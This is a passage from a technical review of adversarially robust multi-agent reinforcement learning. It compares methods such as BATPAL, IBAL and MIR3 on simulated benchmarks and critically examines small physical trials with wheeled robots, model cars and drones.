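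Some failures don't show in the averages. On the map with three marines a side, WALL won 70% of its battles under gradient noise, compared with 76% for ordinary QMIX. On the same map, the win rate against the evolved attackers was 46% with training on gradient noise and 63% without it. Both gaps are within the variation between training runs and may be due to chance, but neither result shows any sign of transfer. Against the split-team attack, every method except IBAL, which trained on it, won at most 14% of its battles on average.

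Protection was also partial in Go. The separately trained adversary beat the nine-round program in 81% of games at 512 visits but in only 4% at 4,096 visits, where its training stopped making progress. The original adversary had needed much less effort to beat the undefended program at that level. A defence that only increases the effort an attack requires is still useful if the likely attackers have limited resources. It is less useful against wind or worn motors, because these disturbances don't depend on an attacker's effort.

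### Adversaries with unknown aims

Kazari and Dán try to widen the uncertainty set by preparing a team for adversaries of every severity. They argue that a compromised or faulty agent may not be trying to minimise the team's reward, and that a team prepared only for the worst can respond badly to something milder. Their method, BATPAL, measures severity by the damage an adversary does to an ordinary team:

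$$\eta=\frac{V_{\max}-V}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}.$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is the ordinary team's clean return, $V_{\min}$ is its return with the most harmful possible traitor, and $V$ is its return with the adversary being measured. If the clean return is 100 and the worst traitor reduces it to 20, an adversary that reduces it to 60 has a severity of 0.5.

The method divides severity into four equal bands and trains one adversary for each. Each adversary tries to harm the team being trained as much as it can, but its effect on a frozen ordinary team must stay within its band. This keeps the adversaries from all learning the same attack. The team learns to estimate both which member is hostile, as in EIR-MAPPO, and how severe the attack is.

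The accompanying theory guarantees only that a policy computed exactly for band $k$ of 4 loses at most $k/4$ of the range from $V_{\min}$ to $V_{\max}$, compared with the best reply to any adversary in the band. In the example, this bound is 20 points for the mildest band and 80 for the most severe, and a bound of 80 is no better than having no bands. The result also assumes that the agents see the full state.

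Kazari and Dán tested the finished teams against three adversaries that no method had trained on. One minimises the team's reward, and the other two also try to look normal. Each cell of the table gives the clean score, then the average score against these three adversaries. StarCraft scores are win rates, and the others are rewards rescaled from 0 to 1. The last row shows teams that trained against the same adversary they then faced.

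| Training | Foraging | Navigation | StarCraft, 5 units | StarCraft, 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MAPPO | 0.97 / 0.28 | 0.99 / 0.58 | 0.96 / 0.16 | 1.00 / 0.45 |
| EIR-MAPPO | 0.59 / 0.24 | 0.97 / 0.49 | 0.96 / 0.39 | 0.98 / 0.72 |
| Population | 0.71 / 0.23 | 0.57 / 0.13 | 0.94 / 0.38 | 1.00 / 0.80 |
| Generalised Maxmin | 0.79 / 0.39 | 0.94 / 0.60 | 0.98 / 0.30 | 1.00 / 0.78 |
| BATPAL | 1.00 / 0.49 | 1.00 / 0.73 | 0.98 / 0.65 | 1.00 / 0.88 |
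| Known adversary | 1.00 / 0.58 | 1.00 / 0.78 | 1.00 / 0.83 | 1.00 / 0.91 |

BATPAL had the best average against unfamiliar adversaries in all four tasks and lost no performance when no adversary was present. Its scores came close to those of the known-adversary teams in navigation and the larger battle, but not in the smaller battle. In foraging and navigation, EIR-MAPPO and population training did worse against these adversaries than ordinary MAPPO, so robust training can leave a team more vulnerable to an unfamiliar adversary than no robust training. However, EIR-MAPPO's foraging score without an adversary is far below what its designers reported for that kind of task, so differences in tuning or set-up may explain part of the gap.

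Variety among the adversaries was not enough to produce BATPAL's results. When Kazari and Dán replaced its training adversaries with four fixed ones that differed in how conspicuously they behaved, the win rate in the smaller battle fell from 72% to 42% against the reward-minimising adversary and from 52% to 14% against one of the stealthier adversaries. The fixed adversaries also could not adapt to the team, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit comes from the severity bands and how much from adversaries that keep learning.

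Testing BATPAL against its own adversaries did not reveal its worst case either. In the smaller battle, it won between 55% and 70% against the four adversaries it had trained with, but only 38% against the adversary from EIR-MAPPO's training. All the adversaries in these experiments take over a single agent's actions for a whole episode. BATPAL trains against a wider range of this one kind of disturbance, and the results do not show whether its protection carries over to others, such as jammed radios or strong wind.

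### Training a team to work without contact

IBAL, the method in the last row of the StarCraft comparison, covers two modalities, observations and actions. At the start of each training episode, it randomly divides the team into a smaller and a larger group. It then sets to zero the parts of each agent's observation that depend most on what the other group does, much like the jamming example, where a reading of 0.8 became 0. It also sometimes replaces the smaller group's actions with those that carry the least information about the other group's actions, and the probability of this rises as the team improves. In some episodes the smaller group is empty, so the team also practises without interference.

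Teams trained in this way won 86% of their battles under the split-team attack, and they also did well against attacks they had not seen in training. Against ROMANCE's own evolved attackers, they won 93% of battles and ROMANCE won 89%, but they came second to WALL under Wolfpack. The missing-unit test is the most interesting because it involves no adversary and none of the methods trained on it. IBAL won 80% of these battles, and the next-best method, ROMANCE, won 40%. Lee and colleagues also tested teams with two units missing on the two largest maps, where IBAL won 71% and 58% of battles and WALL won 50% and 27%. In recordings, when an attack drove the healing unit away, wounded soldiers walked over to it for treatment and then returned to the fight, which suggests how the teams coped.

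There are two reasons to discount the missing-unit result a little. The researchers chose the maximum size of the smaller group partly by checking which values did best with a unit missing, so the test was not entirely new. The benchmark also enters zeros for a teammate that is dead or out of sight, which makes an absent unit look much like a masked one, so the protection may have carried over to a disturbance similar to the one used in training. Teams that began with 20% less health, a change unrelated to contact between agents, gained less. IBAL won 55% of these battles, WALL 47% and ordinary QMIX 24%. With three marines a side, IBAL won only 25% with one marine missing and 2% with reduced health, probably because such a small team has nobody to spare.

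Without an attack, IBAL's average win rate was 99%, compared with 97% for ordinary QMIX. In the three scenarios of SMACv2, a version of the benchmark with random starting positions and units, IBAL raised win rates without an attack from 61% to 78%, 45% to 52% and 55% to 77%. Ordinary training had evidently left much room for improvement, as it had when ERNIE raised scores without an attack.

The test attackers came from the same generators as the training attackers, with new random seeds. That is a weaker test than the one the Go programs failed, in which a new adversary could search for weaknesses in one frozen opponent for as long as it needed.

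## Tests on physical robots and the evidence from the field

In a simulator, a new adversary can attack a team with fixed policies millions of times. Trials with physical robots are much smaller because the robots run out of battery and somebody has to carry them back to the start. But these trials can show whether a team is still robust when the simulator it trained in was inaccurate.

### Ten robots and one traitor

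Li and colleagues, who developed MIR3, tested it on ten e-puck2 robots, small wheeled machines designed for teaching. The robots started scattered across a 2-by-2-metre arena and had to gather in one place while one of them followed a hostile policy. The researchers trained the team and the adversary in simulation, then transferred the networks to the robots without further training. They compared MIR3 with MADDPG, M3DDPG, ROMAX, ROM-Q, ERNIE and EIR, the same group's belief-based method. They ran each method ten times, with the same initialisation for every method.

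The robots trained with MIR3 gathered without following the traitor. Several robots trained with MADDPG malfunctioned, and their team failed to gather. The traitor misled at least one robot under each of the other methods. MIR3's average reward was 14.29% higher than the best competitor's.

This percentage compares rewards under attack, not mission success rates, and it depends on where the reward scale starts. A rise from 7 to 8 is a 14.29% increase, but if every run earned 10 extra points, the same one-point gain would be a rise from 17 to 18, or 5.9%.

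Ten runs per method can support a lead of this size only if the runs were fairly consistent. If both methods varied equally, the lead would be significant at the 5% level in an ordinary t-test only if the standard deviation between runs was below about 15% of the competitor's average. In MIR3's favour, that competitor was the best of six, so its average was probably raised by some luck. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023), an earlier study by the same group, shows that ten runs can be enough. It compared attacks on ten e-puck2 robots, also with ten runs per attack, and its own attack did significantly more damage than every other in a paired t-test.

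Ten runs of one trained network measure how reliable that network is, but a claim about a training method needs several networks trained from different random starts, so adding runs would not be enough. This may matter here because M3DDPG used a very small step in this task, and ROMAX's lower bound had a weight of only 1%, according to the preprint by Li and colleagues. Both methods should therefore behave much like MADDPG, yet both did substantially better on the real robots. Either tiny changes in training have large effects on hardware, or this particular MADDPG team turned out worse than MADDPG usually does.

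The adversary may also have been weaker than it appeared, because it had learned to exploit behaviour that changed on hardware. The MIR3 robots chased the traitor in simulation, but on the real floor, with collisions and different friction, they gathered and stayed together. An adversary trained on the real robots might have done more damage. Li and colleagues describe hardware runs only with the traitor present, so the trial doesn't show how much of MADDPG's failure was due to the traitor and how much to the change from simulation to reality.

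### Model cars with a worst-case critic

Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested worst-case training with a team of one-tenth-scale cars that share their observations over Wi-Fi. During training, messages from neighbouring cars arrive late, and each car has an additional critic that estimates its return when false observations affect its choice of action.

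A safety shield then checks every command. If $h$ measures the margin to a collision, the shield looks for the command closest to the intended one that satisfies

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ \ge\ -k\,h .$$

With $k=1$ per second, a margin of 2 metres may shrink by at most 2 metres per second, and a margin of half a metre by at most half a metre per second. If no command qualifies, the car makes an emergency stop. Smith and colleagues enlarge the margin to allow for old information about the neighbours, but the guarantee holds only if that allowance is large enough.

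They drove the cars on a three-lane road and a two-lane oval. The table gives the number of collisions.

| Team | No obstacles | One obstacle | Two obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, all four versions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No delays in training | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| No safety shield | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| No radio | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Trained with random noise | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The collision counts are the same on both tracks for every team, which is unusual for separate sets of physical trials. Smith and colleagues do not say how many trials each count covers. This matters for the zeros, because even ten trials without a collision would be compatible with a true collision rate of about one in four. Smith and colleagues describe somewhat slower driving as a tradeoff for safety, but in their results the full method also finished faster than the version without a shield in every condition.

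The trial provides little evidence about the effect of worst-case training, because no team of real cars lacked only that training. The closest comparison is from 50 simulated test episodes with messages delayed by two steps. The full method had 2 collisions, the version without a shield had 42, and a version with neither the shield nor worst-case training had 45. The shield evidently prevented most of the collisions, and the difference between 42 and 45 could easily be due to chance.

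### Drones that trick their pursuers into colliding

In *Learning Cooperative Strategies for Drone Swarms using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Llanes, Williams and colleagues trained teams of evader drones to reach a goal guarded by an equal number of pursuers. In the simulated game, the pursuers can accelerate faster than the evaders, so a lone evader seldom gets through. The evaders learned to lure the pursuers into colliding with one another and then fly to the goal.

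The evaders learn with MAPPO to maximise their average reward against pursuers that follow a fixed rule, so this is not a minimax method. Under pure pursuit, a pursuer steers by its target's relative position and velocity. Under augmented proportional navigation, it responds to the rotation of its line of sight to the target and to the target's sideways acceleration. The trick works because each pursuer ignores the others under both rules. A defender could counter it by making the pursuers avoid each other, but training included no adversary that searched for such a response.

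The table gives the share of evaders that reached the goal in simulation.

| Evaders | Test | Pure pursuit | Proportional navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained two against two | 2 v 2 | 96.5% | 94% |
| Trained one against one | 2 v 2 | 23% | 9.5% |
| Trained without pursuers | 2 v 2 | 14% | 11% |
| Trained for four against four | 4 v 4 | 86% | 54% |
| Trained one against one | 4 v 4 | 2.8% | 7.5% |
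| Trained without pursuers | 4 v 4 | 6% | 8% |

An existing hand-designed strategy reached 79% against proportional navigation with two evaders, so learning helped. However, the high scores come from teams tested on the size of game they had trained for. Llanes and colleagues present this as adaptability to team size, but it shows only that the training procedure can be used for different sizes. Evaders that had trained against only one pursuer did badly against two or four, partly because they had never practised cooperating. The results also don't include a team trained against one pursuit rule and tested against the other.

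Llanes and colleagues also tested the method on hardware, with four Crazyflie quadrotors in a game of two against two. They first retrained the policy for the real drones, whose motors limited them to less than 1 metre per second. They also changed the rules so that two pursuers counted as having collided when they were 0.5 metres apart instead of 0.2, and the evaders could tilt further than the pursuers, which gave them more sideways acceleration in level flight. In the flight they describe, the evaders first passed the pursuers, then lured them together and reached the goal. They call the performance comparable to their simulations but give no success rate for the hardware, so the flight shows only that the policy can work on real drones.

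### Flights against learned and human opponents

*Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to worst-case training, though with one drone on each side and no teammates. Over 13 generations, each new pursuer or evader trains against a mixture of frozen earlier opponents, with extra weight on those that are hard for the current policy to beat. Training still maximises average performance over this mixture, so it is not strict minimax.

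In 31 real flights as pursuer, the resulting policy caught its opponent 27 times. As evader, it escaped a scripted or human-guided pursuer in all five flights, but escaped pursuers trained by other methods in only three of six. Each pairing had only two to five flights, and a policy with a true capture rate of just 55% would still make five captures in five flights 5% of the time. The human gave high-level velocity commands, and Sánchez Roncero and colleagues treat the flights with a human as a qualitative check, not as a match between equals.

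### What each kind of test can show

A simulator built from measured robot dynamics can compare many teams under identical conditions and search for their weaknesses, but its results may be wrong for a group of robots even when each robot's model is accurate. *JaxRobotarium* (2025), a platform for training robot teams and running them on real machines, provides an example. In a transport task, teams trained with four different algorithms always succeeded in simulation, but the MAPPO team succeeded only 80% of the time on real robots. Its average reward hardly changed (−3.7 in simulation and −3.8 on hardware), so a designer who looked only at that average would have missed the failures. The reported spread in reward, however, grew from 0.22 to 1.16.

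A laboratory trial with a scripted fault measures how much one known disturbance degrades performance on real hardware. For instance, *CrazyMARL* (2025), which trains quadrotors to carry a load together, reports a position-holding error of 6.4 centimetres in still air and 7.7 centimetres in a wind averaging 3.5 metres per second. Comparing the two figures separates the effect of the wind from the quality of the controller. But a fan's gusts aren't timed to do the most harm, so such a trial doesn't measure worst-case performance.

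In an exercise against an adaptive opponent, the opponent can watch the team, change its tactics and try again, and any weakness it finds exists in the physical system. But a learned opponent can't practically do all its learning in flight. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues train each policy for 50 million steps, which at 50 steps per second would take more than 11 days of uninterrupted flight. A practical exercise would therefore start with an adversary trained in simulation and let people adjust it between flights. If they find no weakness, the team may be robust, or they may have needed more time.

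Operational records show which disturbances happen in the field and how often, which laboratory tests cannot. The choice between the tight and loose plans, for example, depends on how often the radio fails. Records are less suitable for comparing training methods, because operators may send the team they trust most on the hardest missions, and that team could then have the worst results.

### Deployed swarms

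These trials all used small machines in controlled spaces, so none provides evidence about a deployed swarm. Both drone pursuit studies also relied on motion-capture cameras, which an outdoor swarm would not have. A research programme at Sandia National Laboratories, which works for the US nuclear security administration, funded the work by Llanes and colleagues. That shows government interest in learned drone tactics, but not that anyone has deployed them, and the method is not worst-case training.

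Armed forces and companies have good reasons to keep the training methods and failures of their swarms private, so minimax training could be in use in the field even if no academic papers or other published records mention it.

### A more informative trial

A useful trial would compare a minimax-trained team with an ordinarily trained one on the same robots, such as three drones that must watch three sites. Both teams should get the same number of tuning runs, the same computing time and, if either uses one, the same safety shield. The researchers should train several networks per method and report the training runs that failed.

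A third team should train with a method that uses less compute and no adversary, such as adding random noise. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots*, report that out-of-distribution state initialisation improved the performance of policies transferred from simulation to real robots by 20%. If a method of this kind did as well as minimax training, the adversary would be unnecessary.

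An independent group should choose the disturbances and fix their strength before training ends, without telling the developers. The disturbances might include a jammed radio, a slowly drifting position reading, a stuck motor and a missing drone. Some should lie inside the minimax team's uncertainty set and others outside it, so that the trial measures both how well the team handles the disturbances it was trained to withstand and whether that robustness transfers to others. The group should also freeze each team's policies and train a new adversary against them, using the same amount of training for each team.

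Clean flights should be mixed in random order with the disturbed ones, so that worn motors and weak batteries affect all conditions equally. Each team should fly from the same set of starting positions. The results should include crashes and the worst flights as well as the averages, since a team can have a good average and still lose aircraft.

Such a trial would need far more flights than the trials above. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in mission success from 70% to 85% requires about 120 flights per team for each disturbance. Detecting a drop in clean success from 98% to 96% would require more than 1,100 flights per team, so clean flights need a more sensitive measure, such as how long each site went unwatched. These figures assume that flights are independent, but flights by the same network are not, so the number of separately trained networks may limit the conclusions more than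 the number of flights does.
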